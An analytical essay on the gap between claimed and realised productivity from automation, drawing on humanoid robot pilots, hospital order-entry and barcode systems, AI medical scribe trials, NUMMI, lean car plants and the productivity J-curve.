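Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid rebuilding sites around their machines, since a robot shaped like a person could in principle move between jobs designed for people. In early 2026 Michael Tam, chief brand officer of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, estimated that its Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*). A person also had to change the robot's hands for different tasks, and it is unclear whether Tam's estimate includes that time.

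Long hours could make up for some of this. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours does as much as a person in an eight-hour shift. At 30% it does six hours' worth, and at 50% it does ten. But the owner needs 20 hours of suitable work a day and someone there at night to handle exceptions. UBTech is aiming for 80% of human performance by 2027. Its customers are still mostly experimenting, and MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests.

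At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid robot called Figure 02, made by the American company Figure AI, took sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. Torka reports in *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany* that within ten months in 2025 the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in around 1,250 operating hours and supported the production of over 30,000 cars.

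That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. BMW gives no rate for a person at the same station, and the welding equipment may have set the pace. The hours are also lower than BMW's description suggests. Ten-hour shifts every weekday for ten months would total more than 2,000 hours, so either the robot missed many shifts or BMW counted only part of each one. BMW's announcement doesn't say how often the robot failed or how often someone had to help it, so we can't tell how much of its output depended on that help.

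BMW found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than it had expected. This is evidence that such robots can work outside demonstrations, although the task was repetitive and in a highly automated part of the plant. In August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, BMW's logistics vice-president, said of the Figure robots moving parts from containers to trolleys that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, which cites The New York Times. In the same article, Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that simpler machines can do many of these repetitive jobs much more cheaply.

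Newer results are better on reliability than on speed. Rivière and Denain describe an uncut one-hour demonstration in which a Figure robot sorted parcels with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. In May 2026, Figure's robots sorted parcels for roughly 50 hours without a break, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention*. A month earlier, Ars Technica reported an announcement by another company, Generalist, that its GEN-1 model had reached 99% reliability on skills such as folding boxes. In the earlier example, a robot that is 99% reliable and stops for a minute at each failure delivers 545 of its 600 picks, which many buyers would accept.

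### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a much harder test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots running its new Helix 2.5 model try to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials and says the scoring was blind.

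The rules removed many of the advantages a robot usually has in a demonstration. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), reports that Figure had collected no data in the homes and that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the training data for the three chores. The robot got no credit for completing part of a task, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. It had learned the chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether it could do them in an unfamiliar home.

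A robot's success rate can be much lower when scored on whole tasks rather than single steps. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys. If it succeeds with each toy 96% of the time and the attempts are independent, it clears all 14 in only 56% of trials (0.96^14 ≈ 0.56). At 84% per toy, it clears them all in 9%. A modest gain on each step can therefore raise the whole-task success rate about sixfold. A maker who reported only the 96% would give a household a poor idea of how often the room ends up tidy.

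Even this test was easier than daily life in one respect, because staff laid out the scene before each trial. A person also handed the robot the basket in one of Figure's videos, and folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A home robot can be slower than a factory robot because its owner can be out while it works, but with no attendant there, a 44% failure rate is a bigger problem than it would be in a factory.

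### Learning from robots already in use

Makers argue that early customers should accept low performance because putting more robots to work produces more real data, which will improve the next robots. Tam described this process to The Irish Times as a circle.

Amazon's results support the argument, but the gains are gradual. Li and colleagues' 2023 model for predicting which parcel grips would succeed had an AUROC of 0.73 when trained on older records and 0.76 when trained on a newer, larger set. Their 2025 method used a model built from past production picks and cut missed picks from 2.23% to 1.80%. A model that had learned from experience which stowing attempts were risky raised the stowing robot's output by about 7%.

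Figure's much larger gain, from 9% to 56%, came mainly from its data on how people behave. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company has committed a billion dollars over a year to paying people to film themselves doing chores. It presumably would not spend so much if its working robots already supplied enough data. The BMW pilot did help with hardware. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel* reports that the company used what it had learned about faults in the forearm and wrist electronics when it designed its next robot.

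A robot that always chooses the safest option learns little about the others, so Amazon had its stowing robots try riskier moves up to 5% of the time and accepted some extra failures. Its engineers also had to keep collecting data, because each change to how the robot moved made older records less useful. Some faults need maintenance rather than more data. Li and colleagues found that a sizeable share of their model's mistakes in 2023 came from hardware problems such as a faulty suction cup.

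## Work passed on to the staff: electronic ordering and note-taking in hospitals

Hospital software makes extra work for staff, just as a warehouse robot does when it drops a parcel and someone has to pick it up. The robot's owner can count the dropped parcels, but the hospital work is harder to count because staff fit it in around their usual jobs. They type in the data the system needs, check and correct its output, and answer its alarms, such as those from sepsis models.

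Electronic ordering often saves time for one person and adds work for another. A doctor can write a prescription by hand in seconds, but the pharmacist may be unable to read it and have to phone. If the doctor enters it on a computer, the pharmacist can read it at once, but the doctor may have to click through several screens. A vendor who measures only the pharmacy will find that the system saves time, even if the hospital as a whole loses time.

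### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which leaves people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Her main examples were process plant operators and airline pilots.

People also lose skill at these tasks through lack of practice. An operator who used to adjust a chemical process by hand now mostly watches it. When the automatic control fails, something is probably wrong with the process too, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less. The operator also knows less about what the process has been doing, whereas manual operators sometimes came into the control room up to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the state of the process.

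Watching for faults is hard as well. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

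Checking a computer's decisions also takes time. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge describes, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's. In other experiments, pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot, while people controlling one simple process did better by hand. Bainbridge concluded that automation is most useful when the workload is high. She did not estimate how much output a plant loses through poor monitoring or faded skills.

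### Errors that an ordering system encouraged

With computerised order entry, clinicians type their orders for drugs, tests and scans into a computer. They still decide what to order, so they are less likely to lose their skills than the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms, but they have to do more data entry and checking.

Hospitals bought electronic ordering systems mainly to prevent prescribing errors, and studies reported that the systems reduced medication errors by 17% to 81%. In *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues looked for errors that such a system might cause. They interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital, and surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly used its ordering system.

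Researchers found 22 ways in which an electronic ordering system made errors more likely. For example, its screens listed each drug in the sizes the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors mistook that for the usual dose. Doctors also had to cancel an old dose separately from ordering a new one, so a patient could receive both. To find the duplicate, a doctor might have to look through 20 screens.

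Other errors happened because the hospital had computerised only part of a process. Approval for an antibiotic usually ran out after three days, and staff put a reminder sticker on the patient's paper chart on the second day. But doctors now ordered drugs from the electronic chart and didn't see the sticker, so some patients missed doses.

| What doctors reported for the previous three months | At least once | A few times a week or more |
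|---|---|---|
| Used the screen to judge the dose range of an unfamiliar drug | 82% | 41% |
| Saw a gap in antibiotic treatment after a late reapproval | 83% | 40% |
| Was unsure of a patient's drugs because they were on several screens | 72% | 46% |
| Could not quickly tell which patient an order was for | 55% | 23% |
| Stopped a drug hours late because of the split display | 51% | 22% |
| Ordered late because the system was down | 84% | 47% |

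On average, about three quarters of the doctors had seen a given risk at all in three months, and between 22% and 55%, depending on the risk, had seen it at least a few times a week. The article's abstract gives a more alarming summary, that three quarters had seen each of these risks and that the risks therefore occurred weekly or more often.

Nurses also had extra work. To record a dose, they had to stop giving medicines, find a free terminal, log on and find the patient's record. They reported entering up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift. Doctors who knew the recorded times were unreliable then looked for nurses to ask when a drug had really been given.

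Koppel and colleagues counted risky situations rather than injured patients, and the hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. Paper ordering also causes errors, and the researchers did not compare the two. They studied only one hospital, where most of the screens were monochrome and had a pre-Windows design. We therefore don't know how far the system fell short of the claimed 81%. But counting only the errors a system prevents will overstate its benefit if it also causes some.

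### One vendor's system in three children's hospitals

Children's hospitals in Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford all installed order entry from the same vendor, Cerner, and each published a comparison of death rates before and after.

*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) studied children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital for specialist care. Their death rate rose from 2.80% before the hospital introduced electronic ordering to 6.57% afterwards. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children in the later period would have died, but 36 did. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

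*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reports a small fall in intensive care deaths in Seattle that could easily have been due to chance. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) reports that Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found a 20% fall in deaths across the whole hospital at Stanford, or about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months.

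| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry began | October 2002 | 2003 | Autumn 2007 |
| Patients studied | 1,942 transferred children | 2,533 intensive care admissions | Nearly 100,000 discharges |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
| Result after adjustment | Large rise | No significant change | 20% fall |

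The Pittsburgh hospital had hoped for fewer deaths, but there is no published figure for the reduction that it or the vendor had promised. The results can therefore be compared with each other but not with any promised reduction.

The Pittsburgh hospital switched over in six days. Before that, doctors could write orders for a sick child who was still on the way, so that the drugs were ready on arrival. With the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) adds that a nurse then had to activate each order and the pharmacy had to process it before the drug was available. Doctors also had no working order sets, which are prepared lists of orders for common situations.

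Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that orders that used to take seconds could take 10 to 20 clicks. Nurses could also no longer prepare urgent drugs straight from a dispensing machine near the bed. Carcillo thought the system probably worked well for patients on ordinary wards, for whom preventing an error matters more than saving a few minutes. In intensive care, the same safeguards delayed treatment.

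Seattle's managers learned from this. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), leaders from the two hospitals worked together before Seattle's launch. Seattle prepared order sets, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

Stanford also prepared carefully. It had 300 order sets, according to *Finally some good news about CPOE* in Today's Hospitalist, and its board tracked 32 measures of the project, including deaths. The time between a doctor ordering an urgent drug and the patient receiving it fell by 20%. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst suggests that faster treatment may explain why deaths fell at Stanford, just as slower treatment may explain why they rose in Pittsburgh.

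### What the before-and-after comparisons cannot show

Longhurst concluded that how a hospital introduces the software matters more than the software itself. The three results fit that view, since the vendor was the same each time. But the products were not identical, because Stanford had heavily customised its version. Longhurst had also helped to lead the project he was judging.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the new system's effect from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. Stanford was also introducing rapid response teams, changing its intensive care staffing and starting a training programme for new nurses. The hospital said in its announcement that the study had found a correlation, not a cause. The estimated fall is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 40%.

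The delays in treatment at the Pittsburgh hospital also can't be attributed to order entry alone. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes that the hospital made together, including order entry and a move from dispensing drugs at a nearby pharmacy to dispensing them at a central one. Some of these changes came with the order-entry system, so a buyer should count their effects, but the study can't show which change delayed treatment most.

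The later period in Pittsburgh ran from October to March, when children may be sicker, but a comparison with the same five months a year earlier gave a similar result. Longhurst says the whole increase came in the first three months. If so, the study covered the hospital's worst months, and a longer one would have found a smaller average rise.

The three hospitals' studies also covered different patients. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, called the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable". Only 284 of Seattle's patients were transfers like those in Pittsburgh. Of these, 12 of 125 children (9.6%) died before electronic ordering was introduced and 10 of 159 (6.29%) died after. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but they make a rise as steep as Pittsburgh's very unlikely, since that would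 have meant about 36 deaths instead of 10.

Deaths are a crude measure of a system bought to prevent drug errors, but error counts can also mislead. In another study of hospitalised children, described by AHRQ PSNet, order entry reduced the serious errors that reached patients, but injuries from drugs did not fall overall.

### Barcodes on the cart

Many hospitals also use barcodes to check medicines at the bedside. The nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and the computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. The check works only if the nurse scans the wristband while it is on the patient.

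In 2008 Koppel and other researchers documented 15 types of workaround, or unofficial ways staff get around the system to do their jobs, and traced them to 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck patients' barcodes to computer carts, and some scanned medicines for several patients in advance and carried them together. The computer can then record a correct match although nobody has checked who is in the bed. A hospital that judges the system by the share of doses scanned could therefore rate a ward highly even though its staff no longer reliably check patients' identities.

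Nurses often have a practical reason for working around barcode scanning. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, describes missing or unusable barcodes, poor network connections and extra steps that slow the work. If a wristband won't scan and the patient needs a drug now, the nurse has to either break the scanning rule or delay the drug. Managers may never learn of a workaround, because a successful one leaves no error in the log. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation to find workarounds in four Dutch hospitals, meaning that the nurses didn't know what the observer was recording.

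### Software that drafts the doctor's notes

Hospitals are now buying AI scribes to reduce the typing that earlier systems created. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the patient's record. The doctor then has to read, correct and approve the draft.

Microsoft advertised its scribe, DAX Copilot, as saving an average of five minutes per visit (Lobentanzer, 2026, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*). Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*) tested DAX Copilot and a competitor, Nabla, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of the two scribes or to their usual way of working for two months from November 2024.

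Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note than the comparison group. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, which could have been chance. The doctors given Nabla had been spending only four and a half minutes on a note, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Even eliminating the note would not have saved them the five minutes a visit in Microsoft's figure. That figure may have covered more than writing the note, so the shortfall can't be calculated exactly.

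Low use explains part of the small effect, because doctors turned the scribes on in only about 30% of visits. But studies in which people used the scribe more consistently also found savings of around a minute. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Writing notes took 4.5 minutes with a scribe and 5.3 without, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. *Ambient scribe in general practice* reports that scribes in the Netherlands cut note-writing by 43 seconds per consultation, also with no change in total time. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds in an emergency department.

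*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that primary care clinicians in simulated visits spent 69% less time on notes when they used a scribe. A buyer who relied on that figure would expect several times the saving that doctors in Singapore achieved with real patients. Even in the simulation, total visit length did not fall significantly once the researchers included the time spent reviewing and editing notes.

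The other randomised trial took place at UW Health in Wisconsin. According to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, 66 clinicians got the scribe in three groups of 22. Their start times were assigned at random, so those still waiting served as a comparison at the same time of year. The children's hospitals had no such comparison. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the vendor provided no funding. Clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

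### Editing, and where the time goes

Vendors can report a large saving in effort without measuring effort. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a pilot in the summer of 2025 in which the vendor's "effort reduction" figure was the share of the AI's text that clinicians kept, which averaged 78%. A clinician who read every line carefully and changed nothing would score 100%, however long the reading took.

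Unedited notes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, a study of a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits from its analysis of editing times. Some clinicians probably accepted the draft as it was, but others may have discarded it or edited it later in another program.

Clinicians can't safely skip checking the drafts. The UCLA doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained errors that mattered medically, most often missing information or wrong pronouns. *For the record*, a 2026 review, notes that omissions are especially hard to catch because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page. It also cites simulations in which editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft, as long as the UCLA doctors took to write a whole note. Later versions may need fewer corrections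 than those of 2024. But Bainbridge's point about rare faults still applies, because a doctor who has approved 50 good drafts may read the next one less carefully.

Some of the time saved on notes also goes to other work. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of appointments, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system as a whole. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. In a study of DAX that Lobentanzer reviews, clinicians saved about 46 seconds per patient but did more work in the records system after hours. Adrian Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, reports another drawback, which is that whoever treats the patient next has more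 to read.

### Less tired, but hardly faster

The evidence that scribes make doctors' work less tiring is stronger than the evidence that they save much time. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% with both scribes, including DAX, which saved almost no time. In Wisconsin, exhaustion fell, but the improvement in professional fulfilment was not statistically significant. The doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may answer surveys more positively.

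Weaker studies report bigger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. It was a before-and-after study, and some of its authors worked for Abridge, which sells AI scribes. But *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in burnout in a Hawaii pilot.

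Doctors may feel better because they no longer have to type while a patient is talking. In Singapore, clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with a scribe and 70% without one. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that Rebecca Mishuris, the five-institution study's senior author, thought the time savings were too small to explain the fall in burnout that other studies had found.

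Users' own estimates of time saved are unreliable. In a study of 252 doctors cited by Lobentanzer, 86.5% believed they were spending less time on notes, but this belief was unrelated to the change in their logged time. A hospital may still find a scribe worth buying if it wants happier doctors, but it needs to measure the time saved if it plans to cover the scribe's cost by booking more patients.

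### A time account for one note

The saving from a scribe is what remains after the doctor has checked its work:

net time saved = writing time avoided − time spent checking and correcting − time spent on later repairs

In the UCLA trial, doctors using the Nabla scribe went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. But doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster over the same period, so Nabla accounts for only 23 seconds of the drop.

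The 23-second saving is an average over all notes, and doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If Nabla did not affect their other notes, it saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted (23 ÷ 0.295). Doctors would have spent about 4 minutes 12 seconds on such a note without Nabla, and still spent about 2 minutes 54 seconds with it.

The trial measured time spent working on the note but not time spent correcting mistakes later, such as by phoning a patient about a wrong instruction. The account below uses an invented figure of one ten-minute correction for every 20 drafted notes.

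| For each note that Nabla drafted | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Writing time avoided | 4:12 |
| Checking, correcting and completing the draft | −2:54 |
| Later repairs (invented) | −0:30 |
| Net time saved | 0:48 |

Checking and correcting the scribe's drafts took more than two thirds of the writing time the scribe saved. This estimate is rough because, given the trial's margin of error, the scribe could have saved anywhere from about 15 seconds to two and a half minutes per drafted note before checking and correcting. Doctors also chose when to use the scribe and may have picked the visits where it helped most.

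A doctor with 20 visits a day who used Nabla for six of them would save about eight minutes, before any time spent repairing notes. Using it for all 20 would save 26 minutes if it worked equally well each time, which is close to the 22 minutes in Wisconsin. A saving of five minutes a visit would have been 100 minutes a day. One ten-minute repair for every eight drafted notes would cancel the saving. So would longer notes, if each one took five colleagues an extra 15 seconds apiece to read.

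## Whether time and reorganisation close the gap

The doctors in the UCLA trial had their AI scribes for only two months and did not use them in most visits. A seller could reply that the product worked but the doctors had not yet changed how they ran appointments, or that the researchers stopped measuring too early. The Postal Service defended its slow mail sorters in a similar way. If this defence is right, many machines fell short because their users were still adjusting or managed them poorly, and vendors did not oversell them.

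The American Prospect's *New Industrial Culture Journeys Toward Collaboration* (1991) argued that US industrial productivity would depend on how managers organised a few relationships, including the one between workers and technology.

### Flexible machines used inflexibly

A flexible manufacturing system is a group of general-purpose machine tools supervised by a computer, with automatic equipment that moves parts between them. Its main attraction is that it can switch to making a different part without anyone rebuilding the line. In *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared American and Japanese systems. The systems were similar in size, averaging seven machine tools in the United States and six in Japan.

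| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | 35 | 60 |
| Different parts made per system | 10 | 93 |
| Share of available time spent cutting metal | 52% | 84% |
| Systems that ran for some of the time with no staff present | 0 | 18 |

A company that makes only ten parts on a flexible system has paid for flexibility it doesn't use. Jaikumar blamed the managers, not the technology. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) suggests how this happens. Factories used to long runs of one product tend to run flexible machines the same way. They also leave installation and debugging to vendors or specialists, who take what they have learned to the next job. In the Japanese approach, the people who will operate the machine often install and debug it themselves, and they keep improving it afterwards.

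Changing the dies in a stamping press once commonly took several hours, but most Japanese plants cut this to under ten minutes, often without much new equipment. A press scheduled for 16 hours a day with two die changes loses half that time if each change takes four hours, but only about 2% if each takes ten minutes.

Newness probably does not explain the American systems' poor results. Darrow (1986), in *A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations*, found that the number of machines in such systems was growing more slowly in the United States than in Japan, so the American systems were probably older on average. But part of the difference that Jaikumar attributed to management may have been a difference between makers and buyers of such equipment. Machine tools made up 61% of the known products of the Japanese systems in Darrow's survey, so many of the Japanese users probably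 made this kind of equipment themselves and would have known far more about it than an ordinary customer.

### NUMMI

General Motors tried both more automation and better organisation in the 1980s. According to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw in 1982, with 4,000 robots that were supposed to cut up to two years from its five-year production cycle. New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between GM and Toyota, made its first car in December 1984 at a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years before.

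Adler, Goldoftas and Levine call NUMMI "at best a mid-technology factory", with a few robots, in *Stability and Change at NUMMI* (1997). Apart from a new stamping plant, the building had hardly changed. Of the first production workers, 99% had worked there for GM, and they kept the same union. The big change was that Toyota now ran the plant. Small teams rotated between jobs and wrote their own detailed work instructions, and any worker who saw a fault could stop the line. Production workers had more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while American car workers typically got no more than 40 in their first year.

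*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) gives the results of a comparison of NUMMI, GM's Framingham plant, and Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan on which NUMMI was modelled. John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked at NUMMI as an engineer, made the comparison.

| | GM Framingham | GM Fremont, 1978 | NUMMI, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
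| Hours of labour per car | 40.7 | 43.1 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Hours after adjustment | 30.8 | unclear | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Reliability score (higher is better) | 2.1–3.0 | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

The adjustment accounts for differences in the cars, rest breaks and how much of the welding was automated. (The adjusted total printed for the old Fremont plant is 48.5 hours, but its two components add up to only 29.1.) NUMMI needed about half as many hours per car as the old Fremont plant before adjustment, and 36% fewer than Framingham after adjustment.

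NUMMI differed from the old plant in more than its management. Its first car was a renamed Toyota Corolla, a design that Toyota had already made easy to build. The workers also had reason to fear losing their jobs again, since 40% of those laid off from the old plant were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, a union official at NUMMI, told Adler that fear could not explain the improvement, because many other plants had closed and laid people off without improving like this. NUMMI also screened applicants with three days of tests, but it rehired most of them, including the union's leaders.

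NUMMI is good evidence that reorganisation can transform a factory, but much weaker evidence that it can make disappointing automation work, because the plant had little automation. Its efficiency also did not protect it from weak demand. During 1987, sales were so far below expectations that managers slowed the line from one car every 54 seconds to one every 78.

GM also found NUMMI hard to copy. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) reports that GM took more than two decades to adopt Toyota's practices consistently. A vice-president once ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. In another attempt, workers learned statistical quality control, made many suggestions and filled in charts, but managers had assigned nobody to read them, and the workers soon gave up. If a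 machine reaches its claimed performance only after a change on this scale, its price is a small part of what the buyer has to spend.

### Automation with and without reorganisation

Comparing many plants can separate the two effects better than looking at NUMMI alone. MacDuffie and Krafcik studied 62 car plants around the world and sorted them by how many production steps they had automated and how they organised work. Lean plants kept small stocks and relied on trained teams to solve problems. Mass-production plants kept large stocks and gave workers narrow jobs. *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) explains that the researchers counted the same standard activities at every plant and adjusted for absences and for each car's size and options. They did not adjust for automation, because they wanted to measure its effect.

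| Type of plant | Hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production, less automated | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, more automated | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, less automated (very few plants) | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, more automated | 22 | 49 |

The more automated mass-production plants took eight hours longer per car than equally modern lean plants and had about 60% more defects. They also took about ten hours longer than NUMMI did in 1986, although the two studies adjusted the hours differently.

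MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant needs lean production to use a high level of automation effectively, but their averages support a weaker conclusion. Among mass-production plants, those with more automation averaged 11 fewer hours per car and 25 fewer defects. Among lean plants, those with more automation averaged 13 fewer hours and 24 fewer defects. Automation therefore seems to have helped almost as much where managers had not reorganised the work, and reorganisation brought a separate gain.

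Other results favour their view more. Automation and hours were much more strongly correlated among lean plants (−0.79) than among mass-production plants (−0.56), so automation gave less predictable results without reorganisation. The six best plants were much leaner than the next-best group but not much more automated, with 36% of their steps automated compared with roughly 30%.

MacDuffie and Krafcik also observed that the best companies had become lean first and automated later. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrated Manufacturing* likewise advises firms to redesign the organisation before installing flexible technology. But a comparison of different plants at one time can't show what would happen if a disappointing plant reorganised. In one comparison, NUMMI took 21 hours per car and Volvo's Uddevalla plant took 40. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* raises the related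 objection that a single measurement like this doesn't show how fast a plant is improving.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists call it a productivity J-curve when a firm's measured productivity falls after it adopts a new technology and later rises. Part of the fall can be an effect of accounting, for example when a firm with 100 workers takes 20 of them off production for a year to train and redesign the work.

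| | Workers making goods | Workers training and redesigning | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Year 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Year 2 onwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in the first year, even though the 80 people still making goods work as well as before. The other 20 are working on training and redesign that will be useful for years. Accountants would record a machine built by those 20 people as an investment, but they record training and redesign as running costs. Later, measured productivity is slightly too high, because the accounts include the extra output but not the earlier investment that helped produce it.

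A new system can also cause real losses. If breakdowns cut each remaining worker's output to 0.9, the firm makes only 72 units in the first year. Of the 28 missing units, 20 were given up so that workers could do the redesign, and eight were lost to breakdowns. The firm then needs almost three years of the higher output to make up all 28. A buyer who expected 10% more output from the start would be disappointed for a long time, even though the claim was eventually correct.

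### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for this pattern in two US Census Bureau datasets. The first came from a 2021 survey of factories, before the spread of chatbots. About 23% of the factories used some form of AI, such as cameras that check products or software that predicts machine failures. The second covered about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017, and the researchers tracked the growth of those that survived to 2021.

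Total factor productivity is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. In the 2021 survey, it was 1.33% lower for each standard deviation of extra AI use, after allowing for management, staff education, other software and many other factors. Comparing each firm with itself over time gave a loss of around 2%.

A third method gave a productivity loss of 44%. It relied on plants adopting more AI when their managers did not report a lack of AI expertise. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on that expertise, about 3% of the sample, and the researchers don't consider it typical. It is also fragile, because plants without the barrier used only about 8% more AI, so the method has to scale up a modest difference in productivity. If part of that difference had another cause, the 44% is much too high. The Census Bureau version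 of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve in its abstract, but the December 2025 abstract doesn't use the phrase.

Accounting explains only part of the losses. By the third method, plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, which are signs that AI had disrupted production. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" (*The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*).

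Older plants lost the most. In plants that were at least 25 years old, AI led managers to drop established routines, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these routines explains about half of these plants' loss. The routines resemble those that worked well at NUMMI, so these plants seem to have reorganised in the wrong direction. Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less than others.

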